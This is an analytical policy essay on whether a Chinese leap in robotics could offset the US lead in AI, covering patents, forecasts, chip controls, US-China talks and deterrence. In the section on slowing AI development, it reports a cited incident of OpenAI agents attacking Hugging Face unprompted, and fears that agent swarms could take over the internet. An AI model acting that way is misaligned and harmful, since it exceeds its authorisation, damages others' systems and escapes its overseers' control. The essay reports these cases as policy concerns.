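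A score for a country's current position in robotics does not measure how fast it could advance, and any composite score depends on its weights. In a hypothetical example, China scores 90 for production and 40 for software, while the US scores 10 and 60. With equal weights, China leads by 65 to 35. If software counts for 80 percent, both countries score 50. The choice of weights matters in practice because China leads in robot production, while US companies probably have the best models. The separate indicators are therefore a better starting point than the total for estimating the chance of a leap.

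Patent rankings are narrower. In 2026 LexisNexis, which sells patent data, analysed more than 26,000 patent families. A family is all the patents that cover one invention in different countries. The analysis covered how robots handle objects and interact with people, the design of humanlike bodies, and control and planning. It measured a patent's strength by the extent to which later inventions build on it and the number of markets it covers.

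The table gives the results for body design at the end of 2025. Dividing a country's share of strength by its share of patents shows how its average patent compares with the world average.

| Where the inventors work | Share of patents | Share of strength | Average patent (world = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73% | 63% | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 11% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Japan | 7% | 10% | 1.4 |
| United States | 5% | 11% | 2.2 |

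The average US patent is about two and a half times as strong as the average Chinese one, but China has so many that it leads on both measures. Part of the US advantage may come from wider filing abroad, which raises the score without making the invention better. CSET's *China's Robotics Patent Landscape*, a Georgetown University research centre's study of patents from 2010 to 2019, suggests that many Chinese patents may face lower quality thresholds than those of other leading countries, which is another reason for caution about counts.

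LexisNexis's ranking excludes AI learning models, perception, batteries, compact actuators and manufacturing processes, because companies often patent these as general technology. A breakthrough in robot foundation models could therefore leave the ranking unchanged, which limits its use in a forecast.

The ranking of start-ups has similar gaps. Six of the top ten are Chinese, with Fourier first and AgiBot second, while the highest-ranked US company, Figure, is sixth. To qualify, a company must have shown a humanoid walking on two legs. That excludes Physical Intelligence and Skild, which focus on AI models, and may explain why Galbot, whose best-known robot has wheels, is absent. Tesla and UBTech are missing because they are listed on stock exchanges, and Boston Dynamics because Hyundai owns it.

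Patent rankings depend on how the field is defined. OODA Loop's *China leads world in robotics and other physical AI patents* summarises a physical AI ranking by the Japanese publisher Nikkei, also based on LexisNexis data. Baidu, Huawei and Tencent came first, second and third, and the insurer Ping An came sixth. None of the top three is among the ten organisations with the strongest humanoid patents.

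Patents also appear too late to warn of a leap. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the company files it, so a ranking for the end of 2025 mostly covers inventions from mid-2024 or earlier. Academic studies lag further. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) used data that end in 2019. It found that patents for AI and for robots with built-in AI followed a common long-run trend in China, while the link was weaker in the US. Government support for both fields could produce that pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that robotics improves AI.

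According to CSET, China has led the world in robotics patenting since 2015. More than a decade later, Chan still credits US firms with the best robot foundation models. Evidently, a country can lead in patents and still trail in the software that matters most.

Estimates of training data need the same care. In testimony published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026), the US company Scale AI estimated that China owns about 90 percent of the commercially available robotics data industry and produces data at 60 percent lower cost. Scale itself sells training data and based the figure on internal estimates. Because the 90 percent share covers only commercially available data, it excludes data that companies record for their own use, such as Generalist's 270,000 hours.

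### Forecasts of capable robots

Companies and governments publish the most specific forecasts, and both have reasons to be optimistic. In March 2025 Elon Musk said he hoped Tesla would make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. The company probably fell far short. Tom's Hardware's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier* reports a count of fewer than 800 for Tesla, though that count may have missed some.

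China's official targets have a mixed record. A 2012 plan aimed for a total of 5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020, and the industry roughly achieved it. Chinese makers of industrial robots fell well short of their target of 70 percent of the home market. The government could raise electric car sales with subsidies, but it could not get factory owners to prefer Chinese robots to better Japanese ones.

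Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* describes the newest campaign, which China's industry ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies launched in June 2026 to move humanoids from laboratories into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops nationwide. The campaign may well succeed in placing robots, because the government can instruct state-owned companies to buy them. Such purchases would make the number of robots in factories a weaker sign of their usefulness, so repeat orders from private companies would be better evidence.

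Production forecasts also vary. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. At that pace, makers would build about a million in 2028, whereas IDC expects shipments of just over 750,000 in 2030. Neither forecast covers how many of those robots will be able to do a job unaided.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, but for the full automation of all occupations the 50 percent date was 2116, although the two questions seem to ask nearly the same thing. The survey is also old for a fast-moving field. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer cite Chinese experts who expected steady progress in embodied AI over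 five to ten years, but those experts were answering an even looser question.

### What the gap on Metaculus means

The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and, separately, when the first "general" one will. Together, the two questions seem to offer a way to isolate robotics.

According to the criteria reproduced by Mantic, a forecasting company, the general system needs enough robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people, when given suitable robot hardware. It also has to pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to expose it as a machine, and meet other conditions covering exams and programming. The weakly general system can qualify without a robot, by passing an easier conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learning an old video game.

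In October 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) also showed the forecast for a general system, so the two dates are easy to compare over time.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general system | General system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
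| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap between the two median dates covers the harder conversation test and the other extra conditions as well as the robot task, so it is not a forecast of how long robotics will take. The robot task probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because models already do very well at exams and programming, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two dates. The gap may also differ from the median delay, because individual forecasters may expect quite different delays.

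Assembling a model car is also a long way from useful work. One success would probably satisfy the condition, even if the robot was slow and expensive and had failed many times before. A system built in any country would count.

The dates show that forecasters have become more optimistic about the additional skills. Over a year, the date for the weakly general system moved by only six weeks, while the date for the general system became more than two and a half years earlier. The uncertainty remains large. In October 2026, Metaculus gave a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the general system.

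### The sceptical case

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made forecasts for the period up to January 2036. Humanoids are one of the five subjects in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Brooks expects robots in use to remain far less dexterous than human hands throughout the period. He also thinks walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems. He co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has competed with the humanoid makers he criticises.

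Brooks's main argument concerns touch. A human hand has thousands of touch sensors, which people use constantly without noticing. Videos of people at work contain no touch data, so Brooks thinks companies training robots on such videos will not achieve dexterity despite spending enormous sums. On safety, he points out that a larger robot is much heavier and needs far more energy to stay upright, so it does more damage when it falls.

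The poor results on real robots support Brooks, and so does the fall at the end of the 100-metre heat in Beijing. But some Chinese companies now make hands with touch sensors, and the demonstrations that developers record on robots can include force measurements. Brooks also expects plenty of useful robots with wheels instead of feet and simpler hands, which people will still call humanoids. His forecast therefore counts strongly against robots that can do anything a person can, but less against robots that can do many ordinary jobs.

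Brooks checks his forecasts every January, which few people in the industry do. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he concedes that many things have gone differently from what everyone expected in 2018. A sceptic with a good record on robots can still miss a breakthrough in AI software.

### Multiplying the steps

A Chinese leap in robotics that offsets the US lead in AI by the end of 2030 requires four things:

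1. Someone develops broadly useful robots by then. As a working test, private companies buy one type of robot without subsidies for at least ten different jobs, and it needs human help no more than once per eight-hour shift.
2. China develops them first, or is first to make them in large numbers.
3. The US cannot follow within a year.
4. The resulting advantage is large enough to offset the US lead in AI.

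The probability of all four is the product of the separate probabilities, provided that each one assumes the previous steps have happened:

P = P(useful robots) × P(China first) × P(US cannot follow) × P(offsets the AI lead)

The numbers in the table are illustrations, chosen to represent a sceptical and a worried reader of the same evidence.

| Step | Sceptical | Worried | Worried ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
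| Useful robots by the end of 2030 | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| China first | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| US cannot follow within a year | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Offsets the AI lead | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| All four | 0.27% | 12% | 44 |

People who worry that useful robots could arrive soon can point to the Metaculus forecast, which gives roughly even odds of a general system by late 2030. Sceptics can reply that a robot would have to get about 99.97 percent of ten-second steps right to need help only once per shift, and that the best model in the RoboDojo test succeeded in 12.8 percent of its attempts.

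The two readers nearly agree that China would be first, because the second step also counts mass production. Even if a US lab developed the best robot model, Chinese companies could be the first to put it, or a copy of it, into a million robots.

Whether the US could follow depends on the kind of advance. US labs have more compute than their Chinese rivals and could probably reproduce a software breakthrough within months, but they could not replace Chinese motors and magnets in a year. Suppose the chance of failing to follow is 20 percent for a software breakthrough and 80 percent for a lead in mass production. If the two kinds of advance are equally likely, the overall chance of failing to follow is 50 percent.

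The final step accounts for the largest part of the gap between the two results. If the sceptic changed only the probability of that step, to 50 percent, the total would rise from 0.27 to 1.35 percent. Changing only the chance of useful robots would raise the total to 0.9 percent.

Some of this disagreement is about what "offset" means. If it means that Chinese AI models become better than US ones, even the worried reader might put the last step at 5 percent, because robot data has not yet improved general models. The total would then fall from 12 to 1.2 percent. If it means that China gains more from cheap goods and machines than the US gains from better models, 50 percent for the last step is easier to defend. Amodei argued that with equal AI, China's industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. His argument only partly supports the worried reader, because in this scenario the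 US would still have better AI.

Someone unsure which set to believe should average the two final results, which gives about 6 percent. This assumes that one of the two readers is right about everything, so the high numbers go together. Averaging the numbers at each step and then multiplying gives only 3 percent, because it treats the disagreements as unrelated. The true figure is probably in between, because rapid progress in AI would make useful robots more likely without making it any harder for the US to follow.

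Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an event seem too unlikely. People often forget to raise the probabilities of later steps after assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and adding more steps makes the error worse. For example, if broadly useful robots existed by 2030, their economic effects would be much larger than today's evidence suggests.

The calculation leaves out slower routes that would not pass through all four steps. China could gain a decisive advantage by adding factory robots steadily for 15 years, much as it built up its electric car industry, or through drones that are far from broadly useful. Completing the first three steps would not guarantee a sudden leap as defined earlier, because most analysts might see the advance coming. The probability of completing those three steps is 2.7 percent for the sceptic and 24 percent for the worried reader,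 so the chance of a sudden leap by this route is somewhat lower in each case.

### Signs that should change the estimate

New evidence should move an estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if a leap is coming than if it is not. Suppose someone gives useful robots by 2030 a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, and then sees a test result that is three times as likely if such robots are coming as if they are not. The odds rise to 9 to 7, or 56 percent. If the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, the overall probability nearly doubles.

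Many signs move together, so it would be wrong to repeat this for each of them as if they were independent. Lower prices increase shipments, for example, and a single government campaign can raise both factory use and production.

The thresholds in the table are judgements and apply to the end of 2027 unless the table gives another date. "Raise" and "lower" refer to the chance that a Chinese leap offsets the US lead in AI.

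| Sign and latest value | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on real robots in RoboDojo: 12.8% in July 2026 | Above 50% | Below 25% | RoboDojo leaderboard |
| Chinese and US robot models on the same test: the best US models have mostly not entered | A Chinese model beats the newest US ones by 10 points or more | A US model wins by that margin | RoboChallenge and RoboDojo leaderboards |
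| Working time between human interventions: rarely published | Over 8 hours at 100 or more ordinary workplaces | Still under 1 hour at most of them | Customers' reports and company filings |
| Share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses: 18% in the first half of 2026 | Above 40%, with repeat orders from private buyers | Below 20% | Counterpoint and IDC market reports |
| Price of a full-size industrial humanoid in China: 300,000 to 500,000 yuan | Below 160,000 yuan without subsidies | Still above 300,000 yuan | Makers' annual reports and price lists |
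| Doubling time of humanoid production: 6 months in 2025 | Still 6 months or less | More than 12 months | Epoch AI and market research firms |
| New US magnet plant: due to start up in 2028 | Delay beyond 2029 | Full production by the end of 2028 | MP Materials' quarterly reports |
| Lag of Chinese AI models: 7 months on average since 2023 | Below 3 months for half a year | Above 12 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
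| Effect of robot data on general AI: no large controlled test published | Clear gains in mathematics or programming | No gain in a test at frontier scale | Research papers and labs' technical reports |
| Forecast date for a general AI system, including the robot task: November 2030 | Before 2029 | After 2033 | Metaculus |

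## What a leap would change for the time available to act

Many people in governments and AI companies think the US lead gives Washington a window for intervention, a period when it can slow AI development, tighten export controls or bargain with Beijing without giving up too much. They expect that window to close if China catches up. A Chinese leap in robotics could shorten some windows for intervention and leave others open. Governments that expect a leap could also act too soon, even if it never happens.

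### Slowing AI development while ahead

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they asked the US government to build the capacity to use international coordination to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems help develop their successors.

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

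Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

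Amodei believes democracies can slow down only as far as the US lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. US policy seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better, which would mean there is never a right time to slow down. President Trump opposes a slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

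A robotics leap would probably make this harder. Qian describes a fear that China is doing so well at everything else that the US must keep its one advantage. If Chinese robots were clearly better, that fear would have some basis, and officials might refuse to give up even a month of the US lead in models.

But better Chinese robots would not reduce the risks that led Amodei to propose a slowdown. An AI system that its developers cannot control would be just as dangerous, and possibly more so, because there would be more machines for it to take over. A leap would therefore increase the disadvantages of slowing down without weakening the reasons for it.

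### Could the US slow down alone?

If Chinese labs make progress partly by following US ones, a US slowdown would slow them too. *America First*, a newsletter post, suggests that coordination among US labs alone might then slow AI worldwide without a treaty. The post calls this speculation, because nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese model's ability comes from US models.

In one of two slowdowns that ChinaTalk considers, US labs wait longer to release finished models. If following the US saves Chinese labs about six months, and US labs delay each release by another six months, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The real gap between US and Chinese labs might hardly change.

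In the other version, the government limits the labs' computing power or their use of AI to do research. The US would lose some of its lead, but less than you might expect, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, as estimated, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months (13 ÷ log₂ 16). So US labs could give up half their compute and keep most of the lead it gives them.

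Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion using a more cautious estimate of the US compute advantage, 9 to 1. He argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because compute will run AI researchers as well as AI workers throughout the economy. He considers objections to this view, including that China might pool its compute while US companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls might fail during the slowdown.

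The case for the US slowing down alone is weaker in robotics, because Chinese companies have little hardware to copy and record their own training data. Distillation is also harder, because a competitor cannot send prompts to a model that runs only inside Figure's robots.

Chinese robot developers still benefit from US software and AI models. If the US slowed down, these tools would improve more slowly, but Chinese companies could still collect data, cut costs and build more robots.

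The US would not have to slow its own robotics, however, because the pacing proposals cover the most capable general models and automated AI research. Most robot models are small enough to fall below a limit meant for frontier models, so Washington could slow frontier AI while helping companies build better robots and the factories to make them.

### How many months would remain

A simple sum shows why people who agree that the US is ahead can disagree about a slowdown. If the lead is *L* months, a slowdown costs *S* months of it, and the rival gains another *R* months from some other source, the remaining lead is:

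remaining lead = L − S − R

Here *S* is the loss of lead, which can be shorter than the slowdown if China slows down too. *R* is a gain in general AI, for example from training on robot data. There is no good evidence for such a gain, so the three months in the table are hypothetical.

| Estimate of the lead | L | S = 3, R = 0 | S = 6, R = 0 | S = 6, R = 3 | S = 12, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
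| 80,000 Hours, current lag on tests | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −8.5 |
| ChinaTalk, with two months added for unreleased models | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| ChinaTalk, upper estimate if Chinese labs could not follow | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Anthropic, upper estimate of the lead possible by 2028 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

On the lowest estimate of the US lead, a slowdown that set the US back six months would use up nearly all of it, and even a small gain from robotics would then put China ahead. On the highest estimate, the US could lose a year and still lead by nine months.

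Large values of *L* are hard to reconcile with small values of *S*. A lead of 14 or 24 months requires the US to stop Chinese labs from learning from its models. But if it succeeded, a US slowdown would no longer slow those labs, so it would use up more of the lead. Someone who argues that the US can make its lead much larger and also that China would slow down with the US is assuming that Chinese labs would stop learning from US models but still depend on them for progress.

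The calculation also does not apply to growth in production. Eight extra months of growth in the number of robots would not make US AI models eight months less advanced, and the effect of those months depends on how fast the number is growing. If China's stock of industrial robots doubles in five years, as recent figures suggest, eight extra months add about 10 percent, compared with 59 percent if the stock doubled every year.

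Adding the two would require deciding how many machines a better model is worth, which would depend on the purpose. A better model might be worth more than a million robots for finding software flaws and almost nothing for laying bricks. The amount of progress AI makes in a month also varies. If progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, as Amodei believes, a seven-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

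### Tightening chip controls

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted soon. They would have to stop chip smuggling, tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines and their maintenance, keep Chinese labs from using foreign data centres, and stop them from distilling US models. China might then not match a US model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

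The company expects time to act to run out because AI increasingly helps develop its successors. Labs with more compute can then discover better methods, which make their compute more productive. A ban on chip exports in 2028 also would not undo sales in 2026, because exported chips keep working for years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites Institute for Progress projections that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no chip smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about 2 to 1. By contrast, the post estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would raise training costs by only 1 or 2 percent.

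Washington has taken some of the steps Anthropic wanted. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few.

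A lead of 12 to 24 months would matter less if production decided the outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting weaker models but putting them into humanoids, drones and factories, while US models mostly answer questions in data centres. Weaker models may be good enough. According to figures Kumari cites from the measurement company Larridin, some Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of US models. Those are software tasks, but the same could become true of factory work.

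Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects more broadly to Amodei's essay, asking why people treat model abilities as decisive while paying little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineering talent. Even a completely successful chip policy would leave China's advantages in all of these intact.

Astral Codex Ten replies that a lead in humanoids and drones would matter much less if the US had superintelligent models and China did not. This depends on how useful a superintelligent model would be without many machines to carry out its plans. If it could quickly invent better weapons or win over other governments, China's factories would be less of a worry.

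A more practical reply is that millions of robots would also need chips to run their AI, though Binder's estimate of how many chips is very uncertain. The controls would then slow China's production as well as its development of AI models, but only once it tried to use robots on a very large scale. A smaller number of robots can run on chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

A 24-month lead could also help the US in production. By the head-start formula, if industry doubled every year and the US turned that lead into an equal head start in automation, the head start could offset China's larger manufacturing output, but not its fivefold advantage in industrial robots.

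Tighter controls also risk retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has held back from tightening them partly because Beijing could restrict rare earths, which it agreed to keep supplying under a trade truce. Chan told NDTV that the US AI boom also relies on many Chinese parts for data centres. A robotics leap would make this threat more serious, because US companies trying to catch up would need more motors and magnets.

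China's control over the supply of magnets should weaken after 2028 if the new US plant opens on time. Anthropic wants the larger lead in place by that same year, so the US would have to tighten its chip controls while China could still retaliate most forcefully.

### A bargain between countries with different strengths

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI when they met at the White House in September 2026. The US government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and planned a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

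The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a report. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

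By November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The agreement covers the use of AI in war, including in armed robots, but does not limit how fast either country develops AI or how many robots it builds. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

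China's public statements are positive but vague. A foreign ministry spokesman called AI talks with the US an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

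Anthropic believes the US has the best chance of productive talks when it is far ahead. A Chinese leap in robotics would weaken that position, but it would also give China something to trade. In principle, each country could give up some of what the other fears most. The US could accept limits on its most capable models, and in return China could accept limits on exports of armed drones or military robots.

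Some history supports the idea that a deal is easier between equals. The US and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. The concessions also don't have to be the same size. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, the Soviets destroyed about 1,850 and the US about 850.

In those deals, though, both sides made concessions on missiles. If the US limited AI in exchange for China limiting robots, the US could go back on its word faster. A US lab could resume a paused training run within days, but China would need a year or more to build the factories it had given up. Beijing would therefore want stronger guarantees, or would offer only limits it could reverse just as quickly.

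Compliance would also be hard to check. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's warnings that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier inspection systems took decades to build. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts this and thinks a deal would need either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He considers bans on particular dangerous uses realistic, and a general limit on the speed of AI much harder.

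Limits on robots would raise different problems. The table applies the usual methods of arms inspection to some possible limits, and its judgements are rough.

| Possible limit | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large military drones | Airfields, ports and factories, partly by satellite | Smaller drones fit inside ordinary buildings |
| Number of humanoids made each year | Factory output and deliveries of motors and screws | The same suppliers serve carmakers |
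| No weapons on general-purpose robots | Sales, exercises and parades | A buyer can add a weapon later |
| Human approval for every attack | Written rules and demonstrations | A software update can remove the requirement |
| What robots can do without help | Joint tests on real robots | A better model can reach every robot overnight |

The number of machines is easier to verify than their abilities, but abilities matter more. A limit of one million humanoids would achieve little if an update suddenly made each of them ten times as useful.

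The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, opposes this whole approach (NIPP, 2026). It argues that arms control works by counting weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over chips, factories and talent. It also suspects that China wants others to slow down while it catches up. A robotics leap would strengthen the argument, because robots are part of the industrial base too. It would somewhat weaken the suspicion, because a country ahead in one field would have something to lose from a contest without rules.

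The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments start modestly, by using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify limits. The guidelines and verification methods would then be ready if the governments later wanted an agreement.

### Preventive motives and deterrence

A country that expects to fall behind might also consider a preventive war, which means attacking before it becomes weaker. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why negotiation can fail to avoid such a war. The rising side could promise not to exploit its future strength, and both sides would be better off if it kept that promise, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger. The declining side knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

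For example, suppose a country would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only 40 percent after its rival's leap, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. Fighting today would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total to that country. After the leap, the rival could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave the declining country with at most 0.5, so it could expect more from a war today than from any deal the rival would honour later.

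In general, no such deal exists when the fall in the chance of winning is greater than the two sides' combined losses from the war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the losses add up to 0.2. If each side's losses were 0.4, the total would be 0.8 and a deal would always be possible. This is the main reason to doubt that the argument applies to two nuclear powers, since each could lose more in a war than anything it might win.

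Uncertainty about whether a leap will happen weakens the argument further. Suppose the two countries usually settle halfway between the least that each would accept. In the example, peace is then worth 0.7 to the declining country without a leap and 0.4 after one. If the leap has a 12 percent chance, waiting is worth 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.66, more than the 0.6 from fighting. The country would prefer war only if it thought the chance of a leap was more than about 33 percent.

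Both countries could see themselves as the declining one, since US leaders might fear Chinese factories full of robots and Chinese leaders might fear a US superintelligence. Anthropic describes an overwhelming US advantage in AI as a powerful deterrent to aggression, but Bauschard asks how China would react to the prospect of one. If Beijing expected the advantage to be permanent, it could have a reason to act before the US achieved it. Strong robotics might weaken that motive by making China feel safer, but it would probably give Washington more reason to act early.

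In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using these fears as a source of stability, through a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try. The paper describes this as roughly the situation countries are already in, and recommends clearer communication about which actions would lead to which responses.

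Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival may not notice when an AI project becomes dangerous. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argued that the point at which countries should respond is too vague and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, wanted countries to draw the line much earlier, since nobody can tell how close a project is to superintelligence. If the line is vague, one country may cross it unknowingly and another may attack too early.

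The proposal fits robotics even less well. A bid for superintelligence might depend on a few very large data centres, whereas China's robot industry is spread across many makers and suppliers. Its growth also looks much like ordinary business, with no single moment when a lead in production becomes an intolerable threat. A country that threatened to attack factories for making too many robots would struggle to be believed, and if it attacked, it would be starting a war over trade.

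After a leap, deterrence might therefore discourage the US from a sudden bid for dominance through AI, but not China from seeking a similar position through production. The US would then have less reason to accept the arrangement, but also less reason to rush, because a lead in production takes years to build and other countries can see it coming. In that time, investment, alliances and new suppliers could reduce the danger without the risk of war.

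### Missing a real leap, or acting on a false one

A government can fail to notice a real leap or respond to one that isn't happening. Whether it should act depends on the probability of a leap and the cost of each mistake. If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* is the loss that acting would prevent if the leap were real, acting makes sense when the probability of a leap is greater than:

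F ÷ (F + M)

The ratios in the table are illustrations.

| Action | F compared with M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a second source of magnets | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Tighten chip controls because of robots | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Give up a planned AI slowdown | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Sabotage a rival's industry | 3 to 1 | 75% |

In the earlier illustrative estimates, a sceptic puts the chance of a Chinese leap offsetting the US lead by the end of 2030 at 0.3 percent, and a worried reader puts it at 12 percent. The worried reader would support only the first two actions. The sceptic would support none of them because of a leap alone, but there may be other reasons to support them. For example, a second source of magnets would also help carmakers. The ratios can also change, since anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI is the greater danger would set the threshold for giving up a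 slowdown well above 50 percent.

The best-known false alarm of this kind is the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, two months later. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 a year or two after that. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

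By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now put the true number at about four. The US had several times as many. Soviet leaders had encouraged the overestimate by boasting about their missile production, and US analysts had based their forecasts partly on what Soviet factories could make rather than on missiles anyone had seen.

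The mistake was expensive and probably dangerous. Fear of a missile gap helped build support for a large US programme, which eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviets then really were behind, which many historians count among the reasons they sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

Forecasts about robots could go wrong in the same way. Makers such as UBTech have far more capacity than they use, so estimates based on factory capacity would greatly overstate the number of robots at work. Official plans and record sprints can also mislead, as Soviet boasts did. Robots are easier to count than missiles because companies sell them openly, but their abilities are harder to judge. Independent tests and records of how often people have to step in could correct such errors, as satellites did in 1961.

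The US has also underestimated how quickly a rival would catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when US intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. About five months later, President Truman announced that the US would develop the hydrogen bomb. His advisers had little time to debate the decision.

If the US failed to foresee a Chinese leap in robotics, it would mainly lose time. Even if Chinese robots suddenly became good enough for most factory work, US companies would need years to replace Chinese motors and magnets. The government can shorten that delay only by paying for factories to make these parts before it knows whether a leap is coming. Some of that money would be wasted if no leap came, but the US could stop the spending at any time. It could not do that with an attack, and it might not be able to with an AI race that it had sped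 up by mistake.
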